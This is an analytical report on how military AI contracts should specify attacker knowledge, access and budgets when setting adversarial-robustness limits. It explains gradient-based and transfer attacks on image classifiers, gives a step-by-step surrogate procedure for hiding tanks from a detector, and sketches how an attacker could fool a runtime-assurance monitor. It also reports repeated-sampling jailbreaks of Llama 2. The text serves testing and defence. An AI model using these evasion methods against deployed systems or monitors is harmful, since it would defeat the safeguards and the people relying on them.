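# Specifying attacker knowledge, access and budget in military AI robustness requirements

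## Attack success rates and the assumptions behind them

Adversarial robustness is an AI system's ability to keep working correctly when someone deliberately manipulates its inputs. It matters to armed forces because enemies have strong reasons to fool military AI systems, such as a program that identifies vehicles in drone footage or a language model that sorts intelligence reports. A military buyer may therefore require robustness in the contract, and the natural way to do so is to set a numerical limit, such as "attack success rate no higher than 20 percent".

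The 20 percent line cannot be tested as written because it has no threat model, which is a stated set of assumptions about an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. Suppose the system is an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture a label such as "tank" or "bus". The contractor could add faint random noise to the test pictures, record hardly any errors and report that the system complies. A government tester could paste a picture of a bus over every tank and record a failure nearly every time. Both would have measured an attack success rate, but for different attackers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

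### How an attacker alters an input

An adversarial input, or adversarial example, is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint calculated pattern to a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the result a gibbon with high confidence. The change to each pixel was about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and a person still sees a panda.

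The pattern comes from the same calculation that trains the network. During training, software computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is, and then a gradient, which gives for each of the network's parameters the direction of change that would raise or lower the loss. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and computes the gradient for the pixels instead. Its sign shows, pixel by pixel, whether brightening or darkening makes the error worse. Goodfellow and colleagues' "fast gradient sign method" then shifts every pixel at once:

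x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, J the loss, and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives a version for an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer. The attacker computes the loss for the desired label and subtracts the perturbation instead of adding it, which moves the image towards that label. In both versions the attacker needs θ to compute the gradient exactly, which gives an advantage to a white-box attacker, one who has the model's architecture and parameters.

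Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes matter using a simple model, a weighted sum of n inputs. If the weights have average size m and the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by ε × m × n. An image can have so many pixels that the sum moves a lot even though each pixel barely changes. With ε at 0.007, an average weight size of 0.01 and 100,000 inputs, the sum moves by 7. Random noise of the same size moves the sum far less because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel, so the contractor's noise test above would have proved almost nothing.

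The same paper includes a small demonstration of how much the measured rate depends on the attacker. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε set at 0.25, a network misread 89.4 percent of the examples made from its own gradients. The researchers also trained a second network of the same kind partly on adversarial examples, a defence known as adversarial training. Examples made on this second network fooled the first one 40.9 percent of the time. In this kind of attack, called a transfer attack, the attacker builds or obtains a stand-in for the target, known as a surrogate model, and prepares inputs on it to use against the target. Without access to the target's own gradients, the success rate fell by more than half, though the first network would fail the 20 percent line in both cases.

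The second network would pass, but a buyer should hesitate to accept it. It misclassified 17.9 percent of the examples made from its own gradients and 19.6 percent of those made on the first network. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, and Carlini and colleagues warn that its inventors never meant it as a strong test and that many defences resist it almost perfectly. A simple refinement takes many smaller steps within the same ε and finds better adversarial inputs. The two figures also suggest a problem, because the transfer attack did slightly better than the attack with full access. A white-box attacker can use the transferred examples too, so 17.9 percent understates the error rate such an attacker could cause.

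### Counting successes

The definition of the rate matters as well. Attack success rate, in the sense best suited to a contract, is the share of attacked cases, among those the system handled correctly before, in which the attacker gets the stated result. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the system still handles correctly under a stated attack. Clean accuracy, the share it handles correctly with no attack at all, connects the two. Where any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker,

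robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly without an attack, and an attacker then causes errors on 180 of those 900. The attack success rate is 180/900, or 20 percent. The classifier still labels 720 of the 1,000 pictures correctly, so its robust accuracy is 72 percent. The attack success rate can also be calculated from the accuracies with and without the attack, as 1 − 0.72/0.90 = 0.20.

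*ROOM* (2022), a paper on attacks under real-time constraints, instead defines the attack success rate as one minus accuracy. The classifier gets 280 of the 1,000 pictures wrong under attack, so its rate by this definition is 28 percent. The same classifier under the same attack therefore meets the contractor's 20 percent limit under the first definition and misses it by eight points under the second. The choice hardly matters for the digit networks, because they misread only about 1 percent of clean images. The first definition is fairer to the contractor because it excludes pictures the classifier got wrong without an attack, but it can also make a poor classifier look good. A classifier that is right on only 500 of the 1,000 pictures, and loses 100 of those under attack, has the same 20 percent success rate but a robust accuracy of 40 percent. The buyer therefore needs clean accuracy alongside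 the attack success rate.

The conversion fails when the attacker wants a specific wrong answer. Suppose the aim is to have vehicles labelled "bus", and the attack turns 90 of the 900 pictures into buses and causes assorted other errors in another 90. Only the "bus" errors count as successes, so the attack success rate is 10 percent and the formula would give a robust accuracy of 81 percent. The true figure is still 72 percent, because robust accuracy counts all 180 errors.

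A tester who tries several attacks must also choose how to combine the results. If one method defeats 100 of the 900 pictures and a second defeats a different 100, each has a success rate of 11 percent and the system seems to pass comfortably. But an attacker who uses whichever method works on a given picture succeeds on 22 percent of them. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting a picture as defeated if any of the attacks works on it.

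### What describes an attacker

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In poisoning attacks, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model during training, which raises separate problems of supply and custody. The 20 percent line concerns evasion attacks, which target the inputs of a finished model.

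NIST's taxonomy lists three broad attacker goals: making the system unavailable, making it produce wrong results (an "integrity violation"), and extracting private information from it. Evasion falls under the second. A contract needs to be more specific, because some errors matter more than others. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. A buyer of a vehicle detector likewise has to choose whether the attacker's goal is to make it miss a tank, report a tank where there is none, or make any error at all, since the same attack will have a different success rate for each.

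**Knowledge.** The taxonomy distinguishes white-box, gray-box and black-box attackers. Its white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data. Its gray-box category covers everyone between full knowledge and almost none, even an attacker who has the parameters and lacks only the training data. For testing, it makes more sense to draw the line between white-box and gray-box at the parameters, because an attacker needs them to compute the gradient. A white-box attacker then has the architecture and parameters, and also knows the system's defences unless the tester states otherwise. A gray-box attacker has some inside information, such as the architecture or the training data, but not the parameters. The gray-box category can be divided further, and an experiment at the research organisation RAND used five levels of knowledge in all.

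NIST lists six attacker capabilities: control over the training data, the model, the source code and the inputs at deployment, limits on control over training labels, and query access, meaning that the attacker can submit inputs to the model and see its predictions. Evasion requires control over the inputs, but not necessarily query access. The term "black-box" causes confusion because it doesn't specify whether the attacker has query access. Vassilev and colleagues describe the black-box attacker as someone with minimal or no knowledge of the system who might have query access. An attacker without any access to the system has to prepare the attack on a surrogate model, and it may not transfer to the target, whereas one with query access can search by trial and error. According to NIST, recent techniques that use queries typically succeed with fewer than 1,000. *Adversarial Alignment for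 LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) uses the term "no-box" for an attacker with neither knowledge nor direct access.

An attacker in the field can have access to a model without knowing anything about its internals. For example, an enemy who captures a drone with encrypted parameters may be able to show its camera as many pictures as he likes. It is therefore safer to use "black-box" to mean only that the attacker lacks inside information, and to state separately whether the attacker can query the model and whether it returns only a label or also confidence scores.

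The **query budget** is the number of inputs for which the attacker may obtain the target model's response. The **perturbation budget** is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification* (2023) rightly treats them as separate capabilities, since an attacker may have a large query budget but a small perturbation budget, or the reverse. When the perturbation budget is a mathematical distance, it is written as ε, and the tester must specify which distance is used for the value to be meaningful. Under the L∞ norm, ε caps the change to each pixel. Under the L2 norm, it caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a few pixels may change a great deal. The panda's 0.007 and the digits' 0.25 can't be compared directly because they come from different kinds of image and use different scales. For a printed sticker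 on a vehicle roof, the natural budget is an area in square centimetres.

Carlini and colleagues advise testers to plot the attack success rate against the perturbation budget, ε, and to extend the plot until the rate reaches 100 percent. Every classifier eventually reaches that rate, if only because a large enough perturbation can replace the whole image. A requirement that caps the success rate at 20 percent without specifying ε is therefore impossible to meet.

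The attempt budget is the number of separate tries at the real goal that count as one attack. If a single try works with probability p, and tries are independent, at least one of K tries works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 1 percent chance becomes 98 percent after 392 tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show the effect on Llama 2, a language model from Meta. An earlier study had submitted 160 supposedly forbidden requests once each and counted 31 percent as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues submitted the same requests fifty times each, unaltered, with the randomness of the model's output turned up, and counted a request as successful if any of the fifty replies complied. The rate was 83 percent. The two studies used different software to judge the replies, so their rates are not exactly comparable, but the higher rate did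 not require a clever attack. Retries can also raise a robot's own success rate. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, caution that 90 percent success with retries is not the same as 90 percent at the first attempt.

**Computing and time.** An attacker who refines an input on a surrogate model uses computing power but makes no queries or attempts against the target system. The test needs to allow enough computing, because a search that stops early understates the danger. One of Carlini and colleagues' checks is to double the number of search steps and confirm that the success rate does not rise. If it rises, the original search was too short. Time is a separate limit, since the same adversary may have a year to prepare a camouflage pattern but only seconds to react to a drone overhead.

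If any of these assumptions changes, the rate measures something else. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate estimates a quantity defined by the threat model, and that two rates are comparable only if the quantities they estimate are comparable. Vassilev and colleagues find published results on defences "routinely incomparable" because researchers rely on different assumptions and methods. A buyer might hope to avoid listing every assumption by naming a threat tier, a class of attackers ranked by capability and resources, such as one of the six that the Pentagon's Defense Science Board drew up.

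### Threshold, verification and acceptance

A military requirement usually begins with a threshold, the minimum performance the buyer will accept. It also includes a verification method, which is how the parties will establish that the product reaches the threshold: inspection, analysis, demonstration or a measured test. The acceptance test is the test whose result decides whether the buyer takes delivery. The contract line above gives a threshold, "20 percent", but no verification method or acceptance test. NIST's taxonomy does not provide a threshold, because it makes no recommendation on how much risk is tolerable and leaves that to those who know the use. If the acceptance test has 900 correctly labelled pictures, the contractor passes if the attacker defeats 180 or fewer. With only 100 pictures, chance has a large effect on the result, and a system whose true attack success rate is exactly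 20 percent will commonly score anywhere between 12 and 28 percent.

A tester can easily check whether an attack on a classifier worked by comparing two labels. For a language model, a person or, more often, another model has to judge whether the reply gave the attacker what they wanted, and the judge makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues show how to calculate the effect of these mistakes on the measured attack success rate. Suppose the true rate is 15 percent, and the judge recognises 90 percent of real successes but also flags 10 percent of failed attacks as successes. The expected measured rate is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.85, or 22 percent. If the requirement sets a limit between 15 and 22 percent, a system that meets it would be expected to fail its acceptance test.

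## What defence testing rules say about the attacker

American and British rules call for tests against adversaries, and one American manual names types of attack. But neither the US rules on autonomous weapons and operational testing nor the general principles of the UK's policy set limits on what the attacker knows, how many queries the attacker may make, how far an input may change or how long an attack may take. A buyer therefore cannot supply the threat model missing from the 20 percent line by referring to these rules.

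### The adversary and its goal

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers weapons that select or engage targets with some autonomy. Testing must provide confidence that they will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must also evaluate whether these weapons met testing standards in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action".

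The directive does not define a realistic countermeasure. Its definition of failure lists jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyberattacks and supply chain infiltration among the possible causes, but gives no strength or duration for any of them. For AI, testers have to verify that it is "robust according to design requirements". If the design requirement is the 20 percent line, testers still don't know which attacker to test against, because that line doesn't specify one.

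The directive gives more detail about the attacker's goal. It defines minimising failures as reducing "unintended engagements" to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. An enemy could cause one by making a weapon mistake a bus for a tank. If the enemy instead hides a tank by making it look like a bus to the weapon, the result is a missed target, which counts against the mission objectives. A buyer who tests only whether the enemy can hide tanks would therefore overlook unintended engagements, which the directive puts first.

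The directive requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs fresh approval if, for example, the expected adversarial countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Officials can judge this only if someone recorded which countermeasures were expected at the first approval. That record would be a good place for a threat model, though the directive prescribes no format for it. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance drone that only identifies vehicles.

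The UK's policy has a wider scope. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to object recognition in surveillance systems and even to language models in human resources. When the ministry buys a civilian robot or autonomous system, staff must identify how military conditions differ from those it was built for, and test how far its performance drops. JSP 936 says the greater risk of malicious action by an adversary "should be of particular note", and it defines "should" as recommended good practice and "must" as compulsory. AI systems must be demonstrably "reliable, robust and secure", but that principle doesn't specify an attack.

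The security section of JSP 936 calls for a "Secure by Design" approach that addresses AI-specific risks and adversarial threats, according to *Implementing dependable AI in Defence*, a summary of the policy by the law firm Burges Salmon. The ministry describes the whole policy in its cover note as an aiming point, since many of the supporting tools are still in development.

### Attack types and the testers' own access

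The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) goes further than the directive. It governs operational testing, which checks whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions, and live-fire testing, which examines how well the system survives attack and how lethal it is. Live-fire tests of AI systems must include the "counter-AI techniques" of data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction.

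This list names methods but doesn't specify how well the attacker carries them out. A tester could include evasion by adding a little calculated noise to ten pictures or by spending a month refining a printed pattern. The glossary defines interrogation as questioning or querying an AI system to obtain information, but gives no number of queries. It defines extraction as retrieving information or features from data using AI techniques, which is loose enough to describe ordinary data analysis. Security researchers normally use the word for copying a model or recovering its training data, so a contract would have to state which of these it means.

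Testers must also consider the "attack surface" of the data, the model and the sensors, meaning the points where an attacker could get in. The manual does not specify which of these points the attacker can reach.

The manual is much more specific about what testers should have. Under it, test organisations should help shape contracts so that they obtain the training data, model architectures and trained parameters in enough detail to evaluate the developer's performance results. With the parameters, government testers could compute gradients and run white-box attacks, though the manual contains no instruction to do so. A buyer should secure this access whichever attacker the contract specifies, because testers need the parameters for white-box tests and can leave them unused to imitate a less informed attacker.

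The manual also requires an independent test dataset that developers never see, which stops a contractor from tuning the system to the test pictures. A buyer can do the same for attacks by telling the contractor the attacker's limits but withholding the altered pictures used in the test. A contractor who had those pictures could train the model on them and pass without making it robust to other altered pictures.

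The manual does not apply to generative AI, such as a language model that sorts intelligence reports, or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The department plans to add both once test procedures mature.

### Searching for the worst case

Developmental testing comes before operational testing and finds problems while engineers can still fix them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains why an ordinary test plan can miss an attack. Such a plan measures performance at chosen points and interpolates between them. If a classifier gets 94 percent of pictures right from 100 metres and 90 percent from 300 metres, the tester expects about 92 percent from 200. That works when performance changes smoothly, but with machine learning a tiny change in the input can produce a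 sharply different output. Failures may therefore lie between the tested points, and interpolation makes the system look more predictable than it is.

The guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. To find the worst case, testers search for failures as an attacker with query access would, using each result to choose the next input. Unlike the attacker, the testers usually need a simulator, and the available tools all assume that the department has accredited one for the purpose.

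A worst case is defined only over a stated set of inputs. According to the guidebook, testers in a typical robustness test compare a model's outputs for representative inputs with its outputs for "slightly perturbed" versions. The guidebook does not specify how slight the changes should be. If the perturbation budget ε is large enough, every classifier's worst-case accuracy is zero, for the reason Carlini and colleagues gave.

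A search that stops early also makes the system look more robust than it is. The guidebook also mentions formal methods, which in some cases can prove a bound on a model's worst errors. Where both are feasible, the true worst-case accuracy lies between the proven bound and the search result. A contract that relies on search alone has to specify how much searching is done.

The guidebook also describes "runtime assurance", a defence in which a monitor checks the machine learning model's outputs and switches to a less capable but more dependable model when they appear unreliable. Testers have to verify that the monitor detects unreliable outputs. But an attacker who knows about the monitor could look for inputs that fool the model without triggering the switch, or could trigger the switch repeatedly so that the system mostly uses the weaker model. Testing with random disturbances would reveal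 little about either tactic.

### Which parameters the texts fix

In the table, "fixed" would mean that a provision sets a value or level for the attacker, and "mentioned" means that it refers to the matter without setting one. The perturbation column covers the size of the change to an input, so a bare reference to decoys or evasion does not count.

| Provisions | Knowledge | Access | Queries | Perturbation | Time |
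|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09 | absent | mentioned | absent | absent | absent |
| Department of Defense, Manual 5000.101, sections 1–5 | absent | mentioned | mentioned | absent | absent |
| Department of Defense, developmental testing guidebook, section 2.2 | mentioned | mentioned | absent | mentioned | absent |
| Ministry of Defence, JSP 936, paragraphs 1–49 | absent | absent | absent | absent | absent |

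No cell in the table is marked "fixed". The table does not cover the guidebook's chapters on contracting and requirements or JSP 936's sections on verification and security.

The guidebook addresses attacker knowledge when it warns that a public request for proposals can show adversaries where American AI systems fall short and what the military wants them for. The department suggests publishing general requirements and keeping sensitive ones for invitation-only industry days or classified requests. The warning applies especially to threat models, because an enemy who reads a public requirement to resist attackers making up to 1,000 queries will know to make more. The buyer can put the query limit in a classified annex, but the contractor still needs to know it.

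The guidebook also warns that setting evaluation criteria too early can interfere with development, because machine learning teams typically train several models before they find a satisfactory one. This amounts to an objection to detailed threat models. It is a good reason to leave some of a threat model's values open during early experiments, for which the department recommends flexible contracts, but a weaker reason to leave them open at acceptance, when the test result decides whether the buyer takes delivery.

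Poorly chosen criteria can also distort the product. The guidebook gives the example of a chemical weapons detector whose contract rewards only the detection of real attacks. Training would then penalise missed attacks so heavily that the detector could produce too many false alarms to be usable. A requirement that limits how often an enemy can hide a tank could have a similar effect, because a classifier that reports tanks everywhere would meet it.

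### Whether the enemy can obtain the model

An attacker's knowledge of a model depends partly on ordinary computer security, which separate documents cover. The guidebook leaves AI-specific cyber risks to forthcoming guidance on cyber testing. In a July briefing, CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity, listed the appendices to such guidance, which cover threat assessment, attack surfaces and contracts. Another appendix, on AI-enabled systems, was due online in August. Jamison (2026) reported in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* that the Pentagon had since issued a cyber testing manual. The Joint Staff sorts cyber adversaries into tiers for use in weapon requirements.

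Congress may add a source of evidence about attackers' access to models. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, described the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed by October 8, 2026. Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to disclose who can reach their models' weights, and report the theft of weights within 72 hours and significant vulnerabilities within seven days. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that the information was still accurate and complete. These duties would not test a model's robustness, but a report of stolen weights would give the buyer a reason to assume a white-box attacker.

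The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the Department of the Air Force, urges testers to separate practical attacks by near-peer adversaries from academic ones. According to its Finding 5-1, existing research considers attacks that need unimpeded access to the underlying model, which are unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems with their usual protections. The chapter also notes that performance often falls as robustness improves. A buyer who requires resistance to an unrealistic attacker may therefore get a worse system.

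Finding 5-1 is too sweeping about the research. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried transfer attacks in 2014, and other researchers have since developed attacks that rely on queries. The committee qualifies the finding later in the chapter, noting that attacks can transfer from more accessible models to the protected one. Protection still helps, since the transferred attack in Goodfellow and colleagues' digit experiment succeeded less than half as often as the white-box one. But a buyer who took the finding to mean that a protected model needs no attack test would have missed the transferred attack. The committee also notes that an adversary can manipulate the environment in front of a sensor without any access to the model.

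The finding depends on how good the protections are. The committee expected cyber vulnerabilities to remain a primary route to AI components, and acknowledged that Air Force testing cannot cover every possible breach. It recommended extending "zero trust", a security approach that continuously checks every user and device, to all the Air Force's AI systems. The Pentagon was then applying its zero-trust strategy only to enterprise systems. The committee also pointed out that seeing the training or test data can help an adversary find ways to make the system fail in the field, even if the adversary never steals the model itself.

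For future red-teaming research, the National Academies committee proposed two scenarios:

- **Without a cyber compromise.** The adversary does not break into the Air Force's systems, but uses camouflage, concealment and denial to influence the model's training, evade the model or degrade its performance.
- **With an attempted cyber compromise.** The adversary tries to break in and then uses a variety of adversarial attacks.

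Separating attacks that involve a cyber break-in from those that don't is useful for a contract, because the buyer can set a separate limit on the attack success rate for each. The buyer also doesn't have to choose between the worst imaginable attacker and a realistic one, which is a recurring dispute in this subject. But both scenarios are still too broad to test. The cyber scenario covers three different attackers, since an intruder might obtain the model's parameters, training data for building a better surrogate model, or only the ability to submit queries. The scenario without a break-in doesn't specify how much camouflage the enemy can use or how long the enemy has to design it.

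### DARPA's SABER programme

In March 2025 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, invited proposals for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a programme to build a team that could carry out such attacks. Military Aerospace's *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025) reports a warning from DARPA officials that there was no way to assess how vulnerable deployed military AI systems were to attack, so the security risks of AI on the battlefield remained unknown. The Pentagon's manual had made counter-AI techniques a compulsory part of live-fire testing three months before the call for proposals, so testing was required before there was a proven method for deployed systems.

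SABER's research team is to assess autonomous ground and air vehicles that the military could deploy within one to three years. DARPA asked contractors for four kinds of technique: physical attacks, attacks on the AI itself, cyberattacks and electronic warfare. A team with all four can test combinations that separate specialists might miss. For example, it could steal a model through a network and use the copy to design a pattern for a vehicle's roof meant to fool the model.

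The announcement described three kinds of threat: data poisoning, model stealing and "physically constrained adversarial patches". The last phrase gives part of a threat model, since it describes an attacker who must put a real object in front of the camera and excludes one who can change any pixel in the camera's image.

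## Attacker knowledge: a RAND experiment with five levels

An attacker without a model's parameters has to build a surrogate from whatever other information is available. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report on military AI, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) measured how much this information helped an attacker against one small image classifier.

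The researchers used CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels and showing one of ten things, such as a car, a truck or a dog. They attacked a simple convolutional network, a type that detects local patterns in an image. It labelled 73 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. Public models do much better, but the experiment required training many networks, so the team chose a small, fast one.

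All five attackers used the fast gradient sign method, could change every pixel digitally, and altered 10,000 pictures that the target had never seen. They differed in whether they had the target's parameters, architecture and training data. An attacker without the architecture guessed it wrongly, and one without the training data had to assemble another set.

| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack | Drop in points | Approximate attack success rate |
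|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and architecture (white-box) | 8% | 65 | 89% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% | 63 | 86% |
| Architecture only | 15% | 58 | 79% |
| Training data only | 16% | 57 | 78% |
| Neither (black-box, no queries) | 18% | 55 | 75% |

Zhang and colleagues report the drops in accuracy, and the last column divides them by the clean accuracy of 73 percent. This assumes that the attack never turned a wrong answer into a right one. If it did correct some wrong answers by accident, and these made up r percent of all pictures, then

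attack success rate = (drop in accuracy + r) / clean accuracy

The table's rates are minimums because they are calculated with r set to zero. An attack is more likely to correct a wrong answer by accident when it uses a surrogate, because the surrogate's gradient only roughly matches the target's. If the black-box attacker corrected a tenth of the 27 wrong answers, its rate would be 79 percent instead of 75. So the gap between full knowledge and none may be even smaller than the table shows. Either way, the classifier would far exceed a 20 percent limit against all five attackers.

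### How a surrogate is built and why its attacks transfer

All but the white-box attacker had to prepare a transfer attack. For an enemy who wants to hide tanks from a classifier, the steps would be:

1. Collect pictures of tanks and other vehicles, and label them. An attacker who has the target's training data can skip this step.
2. Choose an architecture, either the target's or a guess.
3. Train the surrogate on the pictures until it labels most of them correctly.
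4. Take a new picture of a tank, compute the gradient of the surrogate's loss for each pixel, and alter the picture within the perturbation budget.
5. Show the altered picture to the target.

Inside information improves the attack and reduces the work needed to prepare it. In Zhang and colleagues' ranking, an attacker who has to create a data set has the most work to do, one who only has to train a model has a moderate amount, and one who has the target model's parameters can start almost immediately.

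The altered picture often works on the target because the two models have learned the same task. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that networks trained on similar data learn similar maps from inputs to outputs, even when their internal numbers differ. They prove the point for an idealised case. Write a network as f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of numbers that the network computes from picture x, and w is the set of weights that combines them into an output. A second network scrambles the list with an invertible matrix Q, so that φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x), and has weights w̃ = Qᵀw that undo the scrambling. For any change δ to the picture,

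w̃ · φ̃(x + δ) = (Qᵀw) · Q⁻¹φ(x + δ) = w · φ(x + δ)

The two networks have different internals, but δ does exactly the same damage to both. If the attacker altered the internal list φ(x) instead of the picture, the damage would generally not carry over to the second network, because its list is scrambled.

Gupta and colleagues then trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture and different random seeds. Alterations to the pictures worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks that were not used to prepare them. Alterations to the internal numbers mostly failed to transfer. An attacker who prepares alterations on some of these networks and uses them on another resembles RAND's attacker with the training data and architecture, who did almost as well as the white-box attacker.

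Real surrogates match their targets only in part, but a partial match can be enough for an attack. In Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted sum of 100,000 inputs, an attacker who knows the sign of every weight moves the sum by 7. Suppose a surrogate has the right sign for only 60 percent of the weights, and the rest are as large on average. Then 60 percent of the changes push the sum the right way and 40 percent push it back, so it moves by 7 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 1.4.

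### Why "gray-box" needs itemising

Three of RAND's five attackers count as gray-box, and their success rates run from 78 to 86 percent. The attacker with both the data and the architecture knows more than the two with only one of them, but those two can't be ranked against each other by knowledge. RAND calls the data-only case "partial knowledge" and the architecture-only case "minimal knowledge", yet the "minimal" attacker's success rate was one percentage point higher. That difference may be chance, since the researchers give a single figure for each level and retraining could shift it.

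The value of each item also depends on what else the attacker has. Knowing the architecture added 3 points to the drop in accuracy for an attacker without the training data, and 6 for one who had it. Having the training data added 2 points for an attacker who didn't know the architecture, and 5 for one who did. If a requirement specifies only a "gray-box" attacker, the tester can therefore choose among several.

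*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) offers a more explicit scheme. It classifies attackers by whether their surrogate matches the target in data source, architecture and class balance (the share of training examples with each label), which gives eight cases. However, it treats a match on all three as white-box, which merges RAND's top two attackers. Those two were only 2 points apart in RAND's test, but the gap between having the parameters and having a good surrogate is much larger for other models.

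### How little secrecy protected RAND's classifier

Full knowledge raised the attack success rate by only about 14 percentage points over no inside knowledge. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the data set, CIFAR-10, might be responsible, so they repeated the black-box attack after heavily blurring the attacker's training pictures to imitate an enemy with a different sensor or resolution. The target's accuracy under attack rose only from 18 to 20 percent, and the attack's success rate was still about 73 percent. The researchers suggest that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that an attacker can easily train a close copy of the target.

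The RAND researchers advise protecting a model's parameters and training data first, but their results support this only weakly. Withholding the parameters from an attacker who had everything else saved 2 points, and knowing the architecture helped the attacker slightly more than knowing the training data. They acknowledge in a note that disclosure gave the attacker only minor advantages here, and that the military should weigh the cost of secrecy against those advantages.

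A remedy RAND tested for stolen parameters also had a drawback. The developer splits the training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, deploys one and replaces it if its parameters leak. The thief can then use the stolen model only as a surrogate for the new one. But models trained on a third of the data kept only 10 to 12 percent accuracy under the black-box attack, compared with 18 percent for the model trained on all of it. Replacing a stolen model would therefore recover 2 to 4 points over the white-box result of 8 percent, but splitting the data would lower accuracy under the black-box attack by 6 to 8 points if no theft occurred.

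### Stronger attacks and less similar models

RAND's experiment used a weak attack, an undefended target and surrogates that closely resembled it. Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary and recommend similar studies on the military's production models.

The single-step attack probably understates what an attacker with the parameters could do. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) tested five programs that detect faked faces, comparing the single-step method with its multi-step refinement, projected gradient descent (PGD), at an ε of 9/255. With the target's gradients, the single-step attack succeeded 71.7 percent of the time and PGD 99.6 percent. With gradients from surrogates of a different architecture, the rates were 56.5 and 89.8 percent. A PGD attacker without the target's parameters did better than a single-step attacker who had them.

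On pictures from a second collection, PGD's rates fell to 65.1 percent with the same architecture and 66.7 percent with a different one. These figures do not isolate how much the training data helps an attacker, because Serrano and colleagues trained the targets and surrogates on the same collection and changed only the test pictures. The detectors were also less accurate on the new pictures before any attack. The original collection gives a cleaner comparison, with a gap of about 10 points, as modest as RAND's.

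The gap is far larger in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 500 everyday photographs that every model in the comparison labelled correctly, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 4/255. Each attack used a single surrogate and no queries. PGD attacks prepared on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, fooled that network on every picture. The same altered pictures fooled three newer undefended networks, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B, only 2.8 percent of the time on average. The best of seven methods, one built specifically to transfer, averaged 14.3 percent.

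With these targets, a buyer's assumption about the parameters would determine whether an undefended classifier passed or failed the 20 percent line. The result also depends on ε. When Wang and colleagues raised ε to 16/255, the best method's average rose to 71.9 percent, but PGD's reached only 6.2 percent.

Similarity between the models explains part of the difference from RAND, because a "wrong architecture" can be nearly the same as the target's or very different. RAND's wrong guess was 32 hidden layers instead of 64. The researchers also describe the network as having three layers, so these numbers may be layer widths, but either way the surrogate was apparently a smaller network of the same kind. ViT-B and Swin-B, by contrast, are transformers, which process an image quite differently from ResNet-50. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested attacks on an undefended ResNet-50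 from a wider version of the same network, also at 4/255. Eight of the nine transfer methods succeeded more than 40 percent of the time, and the best succeeded about 90 percent of the time.

### Defended targets

Defences also change the result, even on CIFAR-10, the image collection RAND used. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) tested nine transfer attacks, with ε set at 8/255, against 12 undefended models and 66 defended ones, most of which came from a public leaderboard of robust models. Attacks from undefended surrogates lowered the accuracy of undefended targets by an average of 71 points, from 94 percent. By the same conversion as for RAND, that is a success rate of about 76 percent, almost identical to RAND's black-box result. Against defended targets, the same attacks lowered accuracy by only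 2.5 points, a success rate of about 3 percent.

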